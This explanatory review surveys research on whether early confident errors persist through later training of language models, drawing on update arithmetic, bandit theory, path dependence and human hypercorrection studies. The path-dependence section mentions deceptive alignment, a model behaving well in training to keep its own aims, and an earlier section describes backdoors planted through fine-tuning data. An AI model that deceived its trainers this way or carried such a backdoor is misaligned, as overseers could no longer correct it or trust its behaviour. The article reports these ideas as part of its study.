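# Whether Early Confident Errors Become Entrenched as AI Systems Gain Capability

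## What it means for an early error to become entrenched

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. It learns false statements by the same process as true ones, and its developers keep training it long after it has learned the first false ones. An error becomes *entrenched* when it persists even after the learner has received evidence or training that should correct it. People's errors can also become entrenched, and much of the vocabulary comes from research on people.

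Suppose that in the first hundredth of its training, a model reads many pages that say to bake cakes at 450°F, and comes to give that figure a probability of 99%. In the rest of its training, the text gives the usual figure of 350°F, and the model becomes good at chemistry, programming and answering most questions about ovens. The question is whether it still gives 450°F for cakes. The false figure comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which planted it in a finished model, so the early timing here is hypothetical.

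The 450 is an *early error*, meaning a false answer, wrong rule or unwanted behaviour that a system acquires before most of its learning or use. It is also a *confident error*, meaning one that the learner gives high probability or, if the learner is a person, rates as surely right. *HACK* (2025) found that when language models wrongly answered questions whose right answers they had stored, between 9% and 43% of the wrong answers came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. High confidence need not make an error durable. Once told the right answer, people correct their confident errors more often than their unsure ones, which psychologists call the *hypercorrection effect*.

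### What can happen to the 450

An error has *washed out* if later training removes it and leaves no measurable trace. *Learned, Then Lost* (Speck and Shepard, 2026) reports a similar result. The study trained 32 small models from scratch and, at step 200 of 9,536, inserted different passages into otherwise identical training data. Fifty steps later, the models trained on a passage about an invented person predicted it better than sister models trained on another passage in its place. The gap was 0.039 nats (a unit of prediction error) and appeared in all eight pairs. By the end of training it was about 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero in a test able to detect 0.025. The effect of a second passage, about a real person, also seemed to vanish, but that test could detect nothing smaller than 0.079, almost twice the original effect, so the result is weak evidence. The study also tested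 the effect of a single exposure, which is far from the case of a model that is 99% confident in an error.

An error can also be *suppressed*, so that it no longer shows in ordinary behaviour but can return under pressure, after a delay or with further training. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) may show what remains in the model in such cases. It reports an experiment that wrote facts into a model one after another. Some earlier facts became unreachable, meaning that no test question brought them out, and the model mostly gave the newest fact instead. But where the training had used repeated statements, the model still kept about 69% of the original gain in log-probability for the sentence stating the lost fact.

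The model may instead keep answering 450, which is entrenchment proper. A related problem is a model's preference for outdated facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases where a model could produce the newer of two facts if the prompt hinted at the date, and measured how often it still preferred the older one. The rate ranged from 4.1% in the smallest of four models to 10.3% in the highest-scoring. Cognitive scientists use "entrenchment" in a similar way. *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, a review of learning in people and networks, places an "entrenchment effect" at the opposite extreme from catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out old. Its standard example is that adults process words they learned early in life faster and more accurately than words they learned later. In that example the early material is correct, so the effect is a benefit.

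*Compounding* can accompany entrenchment. It occurs when the error causes further errors or makes itself more likely. The model might infer from the 450-degree figure that bakery ovens wear out quickly, and Slocum and colleagues found that planted facts influenced estimates of this kind. The model's recipes might also end up on the web, where the next model learns the error from them.

Three measurements would distinguish these outcomes. Each compares the model with a twin that never saw the error, because any model will sometimes output 450.

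| Outcome | How often 450 appears in ordinary answers | After a delay, pressure or further training | Speed of relearning 450 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washed out | As often as in the twin | Stays away | Same as the twin |
| Suppressed | About as often as in the twin | Comes back | Usually faster |
| Entrenched | More often, despite correction | Persists | Little left to relearn |
| Compounding | More and more often, or with new errors around it | Grows | Little left to relearn |

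The first column is hard to fill in because a single question can misclassify a model. Slocum and colleagues asked their models directly about baking, but also had them write code for a smart oven, argue with a second model for four turns, and answer after a warning that their training had included something false. When the researchers put false facts in the prompt, the models used them well in indirect tasks but abandoned them when challenged. Models trained on thousands of invented documents mostly kept the false facts under challenge. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet marked the same law as wrong when asked to criticise a text.

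For the second column, researchers install a behaviour, apply ordinary training, and check what remains of it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) calls this a wash-out test. Further training can also restore an early error, because a fine-tuned model may drift back towards its pretraining behaviour. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) cites this effect, called *elasticity*, as a reason to think that early tendencies are hard to overwrite.

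The third column rests on *savings*, an old idea from memory research that *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) defines as faster reacquisition after apparent forgetting. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applied it to speech models that had switched languages, counting the training steps they needed to reach a set accuracy in the first language again. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on sequences built from layered rules, fine-tuned it until it dropped some of them, and then went back to the original data. At most levels the dropped rules returned much faster than an untrained network learned them, though long fine-tuning eventually removed this advantage. At the bottom level they returned more slowly than an untrained network learned them, because training first had to undo the suppression. Slow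 relearning therefore does not prove that the earlier learning was erased. Fast relearning is evidence that some of it survived only if the comparison is right, since a capable model may learn any new cake temperature quickly. Studies differ on what they compare with.

### How developers make a model, and where errors enter

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of training, which begins with *pretraining*. In this stage, the largest, the model learns to predict text from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called *checkpoints*. The model picks up false beliefs from false text at this stage, but it would still make some errors if all the text were accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that wherever a model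 cannot tell incorrect statements from facts, ordinary statistical pressure will produce some errors.

*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining. One part is *fine-tuning*, which trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The model can copy any mistakes in those examples, and someone who controls them can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a certain cue is present. Another part is training by reward, in which people or an automatic check score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A flaw in the scoring can then become a habit. Kalai and colleagues give the example of tests that mark "I don't know" as a failure, which makes guessing the better policy.

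Once a model is in use, its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, usually stay fixed during a conversation. A mistake made there therefore lasts only while it remains in the text the model is processing or in notes the model rereads. When developers update a deployed model, often by fine-tuning it further, errors made during use can enter the weights.

Finally, an error can pass to successor models. A developer may train a new model on an older one's outputs (distillation) or reuse old outputs in a new training set. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such inheritance. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality also favoured metaphors with goblins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that the Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions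 of goblins, though the habit was also spreading to answers without that setting. Many mentions of goblins then turned up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which used the word more even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. This looks like compounding, although the account rests on an audit of rewards and data, not on a comparison model trained without them. The case also shows that "early" is relative, since the habit arose late in the development of one model but early in the series of models.

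### Three ways to grow more capable

*Capability growth* can mean longer training of one model, a larger model, or a new model generation, and the test of whether an early error persists is different in each case.

Longer training continues with the same weights, so it can either remove an error or leave it in place. Speck and Shepard's experiment tested this at a single small size. To study the effect of model size, researchers train a small and a large network separately and compare which one ends up with the error or gets rid of it more easily. A better result from the large network does not show that the small one would have recovered with more training. A new generation changes size, data and methods nearly all at once, and anything carried over from the old model comes mainly through reused data, outputs or weights. Similarly, the outdated-fact rates above were lowest in the smallest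 model, but the four models differed in training text and cutoff date as well as size, so the comparison does not show that size caused the difference.

A model can also do better when it has more computing time for each answer, which Bengio and colleagues list among the main sources of recent gains. The extra time doesn't change the model's weights. When Slocum and colleagues let a reasoning model think longer about facts they had falsified, its false beliefs were robust to the extra thinking. A model can therefore get much better at reasoning from a false value, such as 450, without getting any closer to the true value of 350.

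### Which mistakes count

If the model answers 450 once, 325 the next time and 350 the rest of the time, it has made mistakes, but nothing is entrenched. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds of failure by putting the same question to a model at least 30 times and splitting the result:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency to give one particular wrong answer, and variance is how much the answers scatter. One study found that as models of one family grew, their remaining errors on easy questions became more systematic. Their errors on the hardest questions stayed as scattered or became more so, though this trend was noisy. The easy questions matter most for entrenchment here, since what temperature to bake a cake at is an easy question.

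Their headline number, variance divided by total error, measures how much of a model's error comes from inconsistency, not how often the model is wrong. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) works through a case with nine sampled answers. A model that is right eight times and wrong once scores 1, the maximum for incoherence, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right one once scores 0.125. Counting how often 450 comes back would be a better way to check whether that error is entrenched.

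If an unwanted behaviour survives further training, it may be entrenched, or the training may have included nothing to counter it. Ordinary text repeatedly contradicts a false cake temperature without anyone planning it, but contains very little that contradicts a fondness for goblins, or more serious tendencies. Tice and colleagues gave models a choice between a good and a bad action for an AI system. Models pretrained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 31% for models whose developers had filtered out most discussion of AI.

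### Isolating the effect of being early

If the 450 survives, it may be because it came early or because the model was trained on it so many times, and the remedy would differ. Training three initially identical models would help separate these explanations. The first is trained on the false pages near the start, the second is trained on the same pages near the end, and the third is never trained on them. All three then go through the same long stretch of corrective training. *E*, *L* and *N* are how often the first, second and third models output 450 afterwards. *E* − *N* measures whether the early error persisted, and *E* − *L* measures whether coming early made any difference.

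"All else equal" takes some deciding, because one sum always holds:

training before the error + training since the error = total training

Moving the error to a different point in training also changes at least one of the other two quantities. Ending the runs with a long shared phase makes the difference in elapsed time matter less but doesn't remove it. Developers also commonly shrink the step size as training goes on (tenfold in Speck and Shepard's runs), so a page seen late in training changes the weights less than the same page would have early on.

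Many studies lack this comparison. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, began adding safety material after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, so the models that started earlier also read more of it. Tice and colleagues compared documents about AI behaviour spread throughout training with documents added near the end, and the early group received about ten times as many. The late documents still affected the models more before post-training, so the larger early dose cannot explain that result. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, do hold the later phase fixed, but they study *primacy bias*, the lasting harm that early material does to later learning, rather than whether the early material itself survives. Primacy bias is partly a loss of *plasticity*, a network's ability to learn new material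 after it has been trained.

Two experiments come closer. In *Learning Under Forgetting*, Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026) trained a small network on the same 153,600 examples in different orders, with extra practice on some pairings placed early, evenly or late. In one setting where the weights shrank slightly at every step, the network gave the practised answers a probability of 0.42 when the extra practice came early, 0.64 when it was spread evenly and 0.72 when it came late. But there was no shared training phase between the practice and the test, so the late practice was also the most recent.

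Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) include that phase in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They fixed the total amount of music text, moved a share of it from post-training into pretraining, and then fine-tuned every model on the same chemistry text. Models that saw more of the music text early did worse on music before the chemistry fine-tuning but better after it, and the best final result came from splitting the music text between the two stages. This comes closest to showing that early learning lasts longer, though a test before the chemistry fine-tuning would have suggested the opposite. The experiment didn't completely isolate timing, because the early music text was mixed with general text and the late music text was not.

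The early material in both experiments was also worth keeping, and nothing later contradicted it. Chemistry text, for example, does not conflict with what a model has learned about music. The results concern forgetting through neglect and interference, whereas the 450 has to survive many pages that give the figure as 350.

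## What theories of learning predict about confident errors

Whether a learner keeps the answer 450 after seeing pages that give 350 depends on its learning rule, the formula that turns each piece of evidence into a change in the learner. Bayesian updating is the usual ideal for revising beliefs. Supervised learning, the rule behind pretraining and most fine-tuning, moves a model towards the answers in its training data. In the simplest case, both overturn a confident error within a few steps, while learning by reward can take a thousand times as long.

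### One error under three rules

Suppose that only two answers are possible, 350 and 450, and that the learner starts by giving 450 a probability of 99%.

For a Bayesian, the odds on 450 are then 99 to 1. Say that each new page is three times as likely to turn up if 350 is right as it is if 450 is right. Each page divides the odds by three:

odds on 450 after n pages = 99 / 3ⁿ

After four pages the odds are 99 to 81, still slightly in favour of 450. The fifth page lowers them to about 0.4 to 1, which favours 350. An error held at 99.99% starts at 9,999 to 1 and takes nine pages to reverse. No number of pages can reverse an error held with complete certainty, because 350 then starts with a probability of zero, and tripling zero still gives zero.

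A language model has no explicit odds. It computes a score, or *logit*, for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called *softmax*. If *a* is the logit of 350 and *b* the logit of 450, the probability of 350 is

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Supervised training on a page that says 350 reduces the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the model's probability for 350. If *a* is the logit for 350 and *b* is the logit for the wrong answer, 450, this loss equals −a + log(eᵃ + eᵇ). Its slope with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target (1 for 350, 0 for 450), which gives p − 1 for *a* and 1 − p for *b*. Training moves each logit against its slope, so with a step size of 0.5, *a* rises by 0.5(1 − p) and *b* falls by the same amount. The gap between them, which is the logarithm of the odds on 450, therefore shrinks by 1 − p, and the correction is largest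 when the model is most confidently wrong. If the model starts with 99% on 450, the first step shrinks the gap by 0.99, and no step can exceed 1. The model passes even odds after 6 steps from 99%, and after 10 from 99.99%.

In learning by reward, the model gives an answer and a checker awards 1 for 350 and 0 for 450, without showing the model the right answer. The expected reward is p, and its slope is p(1 − p) with respect to *a* and −p(1 − p) with respect to *b*. This is a special case of a formula in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020), in which each logit moves in proportion to its answer's probability times the difference between that answer's reward and the average reward. With the same step size as before, the gap shrinks by p(1 − p). When the model gives the wrong answer 99% probability, that is 0.0099, a hundredth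 of the supervised correction. In general, the supervised gradient equals the reward gradient divided by p (*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

| Starting probability of 450 | Bayesian: pages to fall below even odds | Supervised: steps | Reward: steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5 | 6 | 110 |
| 99.99% | 9 | 10 | about 10,000 |
| 99.9999% | 13 | 15 | about 1,000,000 |

The Bayesian and supervised counts grow with the logarithm of the odds, while the reward count grows with the odds themselves. The Bayesian and supervised counts nearly match only because of the numbers chosen. Halving the step size would roughly double the supervised count, which would still grow only with the logarithm of the odds.

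The same arithmetic shows that none of the rules gives an early error a lasting advantage. Bayesian odds multiply, and the order of multiplication doesn't matter, so an early false page counts exactly as much as a late one. Supervised learning gives more weight to later pages. Starting from even odds, the two-answer model needs about 100 false pages to become 99% wrong, because each page adds less as the model approaches certainty, and 6 true pages then undo their effect. Learning from reward takes nearly the same number of steps in each direction. A checker that wrongly rewards 450 makes the model 99% wrong in about 107 steps, and a corrected checker brings it back in 110. If early errors do last longer, the cause must be something this simple example leaves out.

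None of the rules produces the hypercorrection effect either. Under the supervised rule, one true page lowers confidence in an error from 60% to 45%, which is enough to change the answer, but lowers it from 99% only to 97%. The log-odds fall more for the confident error, but they start much further from the point where the answer changes. If people still correct confident errors more often after a single correction, they must be doing something these formulas don't describe, such as paying more attention when a correction surprises them.

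### What the example leaves out

The two logits in the two-answer model serve no other purpose. In a real network, the weights that produce "450" also help produce answers about chemistry and cooking, so a large correction can damage those answers too. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines "confident conflicts", cases where a model confidently expects one word and the training text has another. Standard fine-tuning on mathematics lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. The drop nearly disappeared when training ignored words that were in the bottom 15% for both the model's uncertainty and the probability it gave to the word in the text.

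Their full method gives each word less weight the more certain the model is of its prediction. It kept the general average at 80.1 and did about as well on mathematics as standard fine-tuning. The method suits a model whose confident predictions are mostly right, but it would be a poor choice for the 450, because it would shrink the corrections that supervised learning makes largest. Cross-entropy has the opposite weakness. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) points out that it does not distinguish a gap in the model's knowledge from noise in the data, and amplifies the gradient in both cases. A developer who wants to protect what a model already knows therefore has some reason to protect its confident errors too, at least until there is a way to tell them apart.

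Networks also use softmax internally, to set how much each part of the input contributes to the next computation. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) analyses a simplified version of this component under gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps. Even with a supervised loss, training keeps the internal scores in their initial order and pushes them further apart. An internal score that starts ahead can therefore stay ahead, although the same loss would quickly reverse an early lead among the answers. The result comes from a simplified model and concerns how the network computes its answer, so it does not show that a false answer would survive.

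Other training data also matter. The six supervised steps are six encounters with the right temperature, and the model may read many pages about other things between them. When the model is trained with reward, other questions also influence each update. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves that a question contributes almost nothing to the expected gradient when the rewards for the model's answers hardly vary. In the cake example, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.1 when the model is wrong 99% of the time and 0.01 when it is wrong 99.99% of the time. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch of questions, so a question that contributes a negligible share of it still has little effect on the update.

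Finally, the reward calculation used averages, but real reward training uses a limited number of sampled answers. This omission changes the result more than any of the others.

### Committing too early to a poor action

In the formula p(1 − p), p is how often the model gives the right answer, and 1 − p is how much it learns when it does. A model that is wrong 99.99% of the time gives the right answer, 350, about once in 10,000 attempts, and until it does, the checker has nothing to reward.

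Theorists study this problem with *bandits*, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among a few actions with fixed rewards. The learner's *policy* is its probability of choosing each action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the baseline, a number that most methods subtract from each reward before updating the policy. If the baseline is too low, the result is positive even for a poor action, and the learner becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done. They call this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes the learner less likely to repeat recent actions, which slows learning but keeps it trying alternatives.

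Chung and colleagues proved that committal behaviour can be permanent, at least for the natural policy gradient, a method that divides each update by the probability of the chosen action. With two actions worth 1 and 0, this division means that, on average, learning doesn't slow down when the learner is confidently wrong, and the log-odds move towards the better action at a constant speed. But with a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of their runs still settled on the worse action, and larger step sizes gave more failures. Each wrong choice makes the next one more likely, and the probability of the right action falls so fast that the learner may never try it. If their update is applied with a step size of 0.5 to a learner that starts with a 99% probability of choosing the wrong action, the learner has about a 97% chance of never choosing the right one.

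A baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this in the two-action problem, and the ordinary policy gradient, which has no such division, also reaches the better action eventually. With three actions, the choice of baseline is less obvious. Chung and colleagues constructed a case in which the baseline that makes the updates least noisy can trap the learner, while a noisier one always leads to the best action. They attribute the problem to the learner generating its own evidence, and prove that sampling every action often enough fixes it. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) uses a measure called the committal rate, based on how quickly the probability of choosing any other action falls to zero if the learner samples the same action forever. The paper shows that using the policy's average reward as the baseline can guarantee that the natural policy gradient finds the best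 action.

Learning by reward can also get stuck without any sampling noise, if there are three or more answers. Mei and colleagues followed the exact gradient for rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which in the cake example could be the scores for 350, a tolerable 360 and 450. Both runs started with 94% on the worst answer. In the first, the learner had 5% on the best answer and 1% on the second-best, and it was close to the optimum after 100 steps. In the other, those two starting percentages were swapped, and the learner was stuck for more than 7,000 steps. The second-best answer held it back, because that answer started out more likely than the best one and became dominant as the worst one declined.

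Mei and Osband (2026) call this mechanism self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Once the learner nearly always answers 360, its occasional 450s pull the average reward below 0.9, so 360 counts as better than average and training reinforces it at nearly full strength. The answer 350 earns a higher reward, but its growth is proportional to its tiny probability. With these rewards, when the learner nearly always answers 360, 350 gains on 360 only if 350 is at least four times as probable as 450. Training can therefore replace a confident error with a milder one that is much harder to correct.

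Mei and colleagues did prove that the exact gradient always reaches the best action in the end. After *t* steps, the shortfall in reward is at most

1 / (c² · t)

where *c* is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. If that was ever 0.01, the guarantee is 10,000/t, which says nothing useful for the first 10,000 steps. For tasks that involve a series of decisions, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, show that the wait can be astronomically long even with exact gradients and a favourable start.

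Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, put the blame on softmax itself. They prove that maximising any average reward through softmax must be sensitive to the starting point, an effect they name the "softmax gravity well". They also prove that maximising log-probabilities, as supervised learning does, must converge slowly ("softmax damping"). In the two-answer example the damping comes at the end, which is why it takes about 100 pages to get from even odds to 99%. Their alternative is the escort transform, which replaces the exponentials in softmax with powers:

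probability of answer a = |θₐ|ᵏ / (sum of |θ|ᵏ over all answers)

Here θₐ is the score of answer *a*, and *k* is a number of at least 1 chosen by the designer. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) notes that this form guarantees fast escape from a nearly certain policy.

Mei and Osband keep softmax and change the update, so that rare bad actions have little influence on it. In the limiting version of their method, the time to escape from a wrong answer *j* is at most

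4K / (Δ · ε) × log(probability of j / probability of the best answer)

where *K* is the number of answers, Δ is the difference in reward between *j* and the best answer, and ε is the probability the learner starts with for everything except *j*. The logarithm replaces a potentially exponential wait. But ε is still in the denominator, so the bound for a learner that is 99.99% wrong remains very large. With only two answers there are no worse ones to ignore, and the method does not speed up the escape from 450 at all. Mei and Osband also give a counterexample in which shared weights leave their method stuck, although a small network that classified handwritten digits recovered from a bad start faster with it than without it.

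Language models have the same basic problem. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that as a model puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the policy gradient shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the others. They first showed the consequences in a maze, where a small network could earn 1 for reaching the goal or 0.4 for retreating to a safe square that was much easier to reach. Under two standard methods, one of them the group-based GRPO, the network learned within a few updates to retreat every time. A language model that could earn partial credit for answering "I don't know" to mathematics problems sometimes ended up abstaining on all of them. Rewarding the network for spreading its probability across actions did not help in the maze, although Mei and colleagues had proved that such a bonus speeds up convergence in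 simple problems. Maximising logarithms of the probabilities did help, because it keeps the gradient from vanishing. In effect, this gives learning by reward some of the supervised rule's ability to correct confident errors.

### Does the end state depend on the route?

These results concern one choice at a time. Researchers also debate whether a whole network's final behaviour depends on the order in which it learned things. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, by AI safety researchers Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, defines *path dependence* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Under high path dependence, mechanisms that form early survive to the end, and a check halfway through training predicts what the final model will be like, even if the model becomes much smarter. Under low path dependence, late training often destroys early mechanisms and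 replaces them with better ones, and similar training runs all produce much the same model.

Hubinger's interest comes from *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only to get through it with its own aims intact. In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* he gives evidence for both high and low path dependence. For high path dependence, he cites an experiment that fine-tuned an early language model, BERT, many times on the same data. Some of the models handled new kinds of examples alike, and others very differently. In training by reward, identical set-ups often produce one run that succeeds and another that learns nothing useful. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest a mechanism in which a feature that forms early may work well enough to remove any training pressure to build a better one. They also describe stable clusters, where a model nudged towards a different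 solution drifts back to the old one with further training, much as fine-tuned models do under elasticity.

The best evidence for low path dependence is *grokking*. A network learning arithmetic can fail on new problems for a very long time and then settle on an algorithm that solves them all exactly, whatever it was doing before. Hubinger also cites work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared training a network to fit the data with drawing random weights until some happened to fit. Both methods produced particular solutions with similar probability, which suggests that the route hardly mattered. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post added that models of many sizes form *induction heads*, components that continue repeated patterns, at about the same point in training. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both high and low were still quite possible.

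Much of this evidence compares one run with another, whereas entrenchment happens within a run. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish these two questions and leave open whether the answers are related. Every run might learn the 450 from the same false pages and keep it to the end, in which case the runs would agree perfectly and the error would be entrenched in all of them. Agreement among random starts also does not show what a deliberate intervention would do, since even a brief one can move a network to a state that random starts almost never reach. A route from the error to the shared solution may exist, but training can stop before the network has taken it. Grokking came only after a very long period of training, so a developer who had stopped earlier would have kept the inferior solution.

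Even if all training routes lead to the same answer, that answer may be wrong. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that predict sequences well have learned the structure that generates those sequences. They found that models could excel at their training task and still not rely on that structure when adapted to new tasks. Low path dependence would therefore remove an early error only if the later data favoured the right answer over every convenient wrong one.

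Whether early confident errors become entrenched probably also depends on the training method, as another commenter argued. The bandit results suggest that path dependence should be strongest in training by reward, where the model's own answers determine which corrections it can receive. In pretraining, the next page arrives whatever the model would have answered, and if that page contains 350, the correction is large. The answer may even differ between what a network does and how it does it. *Same features, different encodings*, a conference talk, compared grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks, including modular addition and handwritten digit recognition. The two routes led to the same features but encoded them differently.

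### Critical periods in deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are simple enough for theorists to work out exactly when the route through training matters. Each layer only multiplies its input by a table of numbers. Stacking such layers can't express anything that a single layer couldn't, but it changes how the network learns. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) uses these networks to study *critical periods*, windows early in development when a temporary deprivation does permanent damage. The classic case is a kitten with one eye covered, and researchers have reported similar effects in ordinary networks first trained on blurred images.

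Their first model adds together the outputs of two pathways, like two eyes. For each feature of the task, a pathway learns at a rate that depends on two things:

rate of learning = (a factor that grows with the pathway's strength so far) × (the part of the feature that neither pathway yet explains)

When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 150 rounds of training, the other learned every feature. Nothing was left to learn when they lifted the block, so the blocked pathway received no further signal. The same block in the middle of training affected only the features that the network had not yet learned, and near the end it had almost no effect. Early blocks had a larger effect in deeper networks, because depth increases the advantage of whichever pathway is ahead. This is the simplest form of Hebbar and Hubinger's mechanism, in which an early feature removes the pressure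 to build another. The network as a whole gave the same outputs with or without the block, so blocking a pathway early permanently changed how the features were divided between the pathways but caused no errors.

In the second model, which can make errors, a network had to fill in a 100-by-100 table from a sample of its entries. The table had *rank* 5, meaning roughly that it could be built from five independent patterns. The network first trained for varying lengths of time on a different table, of rank 10. When 2,000 of the 10,000 entries were visible in each task, training long enough on the rank-10 table left a three-layer network worse at predicting the hidden entries of the rank-5 table, even after 30,000 further rounds of training. Starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 did no harm. A single-layer network showed no effect, but only because it could never predict hidden entries.

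The damage depended on how tightly the later data constrained the solution. With 3,000 or 4,000 visible entries, the early training had no lasting effect, and with 4,000 the network found a solution of exactly rank 5 however long it had trained on the wrong table. With 2,000, many different tables fit the visible entries, and the network settled on one that kept the extra complexity of its first task. By analogy, plentiful pages that give 350 should correct a model's answer about cakes. But conclusions it once drew from 450, such as how quickly bakery ovens wear out, are like the hidden entries, and later training may not correct them if the text rarely covers them.

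## Experiments on correcting people's confident mistakes

In the two-answer model, supervised learning needs more corrections to overturn a confident error than to overturn an unsure one. Psychologists long expected the same of people. Research since the 1890s had shown that competing memories interfere with each other, and people usually feel surest of the answers that come to mind most easily. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006) explain in *The correction of errors committed with high confidence* that confident errors, being strong memories, therefore seemed the hardest to replace.

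Their own experiment, first reported in 2001, found the opposite. Participants answered general-knowledge questions, such as which poison Socrates took, and rated their confidence in each answer. The experimenters showed them the right answer whenever they were wrong. About five minutes later, participants saw some of the questions again, wrote down three possible answers to each, and starred the one they thought was correct.

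| Confidence in the first answer | First answers that were right | Errors corrected at retest | Errors that reappeared among the three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6% | 61% | 51% |
| Medium | 39% | 81% | 86% |
| High | 89% | 87% | 77% |

Participants corrected 87% of their confident errors but only 61% of their unsure ones. Interference theory was still partly right, because the confident errors were also more likely to reappear among the three answers. These errors were still in memory, although participants usually starred the right answer. The last two columns are based on only the 23 people who had made errors at all three levels of confidence.

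Researchers usually measure the hypercorrection effect with a statistic called *gamma*. To calculate it for one person, take every pair of errors in which the person later corrected one and not the other. C is the number of pairs in which the corrected error was the more confident of the two, and D is the number in which it was the less confident:

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose someone makes four errors, with confidence of 90, 60, 30 and 10 out of 100, and later corrects those at 90 and 30. Pairing each corrected error with each uncorrected one gives four pairs. The corrected error was the more confident one in three of them, so gamma is (3 − 1) / 4, or 0.5. A gamma of 0 means that confidence and correction are unrelated, and a negative gamma means that people more often correct the errors they were less sure of. *Prior knowledge is more predictive of error correction than subjective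 confidence* (Sitzman, Rhodes and Tauber, 2013) reports an average gamma of .36 for the 2001 experiment, which corresponds to the more confident error being the corrected one in about 68% of pairs. Gamma does not measure how many errors people correct overall, so it can stay high while the correction rate falls.

### Confident errors can return after a week

Butler, Fazio and Marsh (2011) tested a longer delay in *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return*. They gave 50 undergraduates 120 basic science questions, such as what a camel stores in its hump. The students rated their confidence in each answer and then saw the correct answer. Half of them took the test again after six minutes, and the other half after a week.

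The students who waited six minutes corrected 86% of their errors, and those who waited a week corrected 56%. Both groups corrected their confident errors more often than their unsure ones. But when students had forgotten the right answer after a week, they sometimes repeated their original error, and they were more likely to do so if they had been confident in it.

Confident errors can be both easier to correct and more likely to return because students who fail to correct an error may give a different wrong answer or none at all. In an invented example, students correct 62 of 100 confident errors, repeat 15, and give a new wrong answer or no answer for the other 23. Of 100 errors they were unsure about, they correct only 50 and repeat only 12, with a new wrong answer or no answer for the other 38.

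One explanation distinguishes two kinds of memory strength. *Storage strength* is how well a person has learned something, and it changes slowly. *Retrieval strength* is how easily the person can recall it at the moment. Seeing the right answer once gives it high retrieval strength for a while, but little storage strength. The confident error, which the student may have held for years, keeps its storage strength, so it becomes the easiest answer to recall again as the new one fades. Duke University's *New Insights Into How to Correct False Knowledge* compares this to learning a new phone number while the old one keeps coming to mind.

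On this account, many confident errors are suppressed rather than erased. The 2001 results support this, since most confident errors were still among the three answers students gave minutes after the correction. The evidence that confident errors return more often is weaker, because it comes from only about 25 students. Other experiments have also found that corrections fade within days. When Sitzman and colleagues gave immediate feedback, students retested in the same session corrected 65% of their errors, while a separate group retested after 48 hours corrected 51%. The hypercorrection effect was not reliably smaller in the second group.

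Andrew Butler concluded that showing people the right answer once does not lastingly correct a deeply entrenched error. He suggested having students practise recalling the right answer because this helps people retain other material, but the 2011 experiment did not test his suggestion.

### Surprise or prior knowledge

The hypercorrection effect may occur because people are surprised to learn that a confident answer was wrong, and so pay more attention to the right one. Butterfield and Metcalfe tested this in 2006 by showing participants each correct answer for 1.5 seconds and asking them to press the space bar if they heard a faint tone. Participants missed more tones when the correct answer contradicted a confident error than when it contradicted an unsure one. They were also more likely to correct an error later if they had missed the tone that came with its correction. As the surprise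 explanation predicts, they missed more tones when an unsure answer turned out to be right, too.

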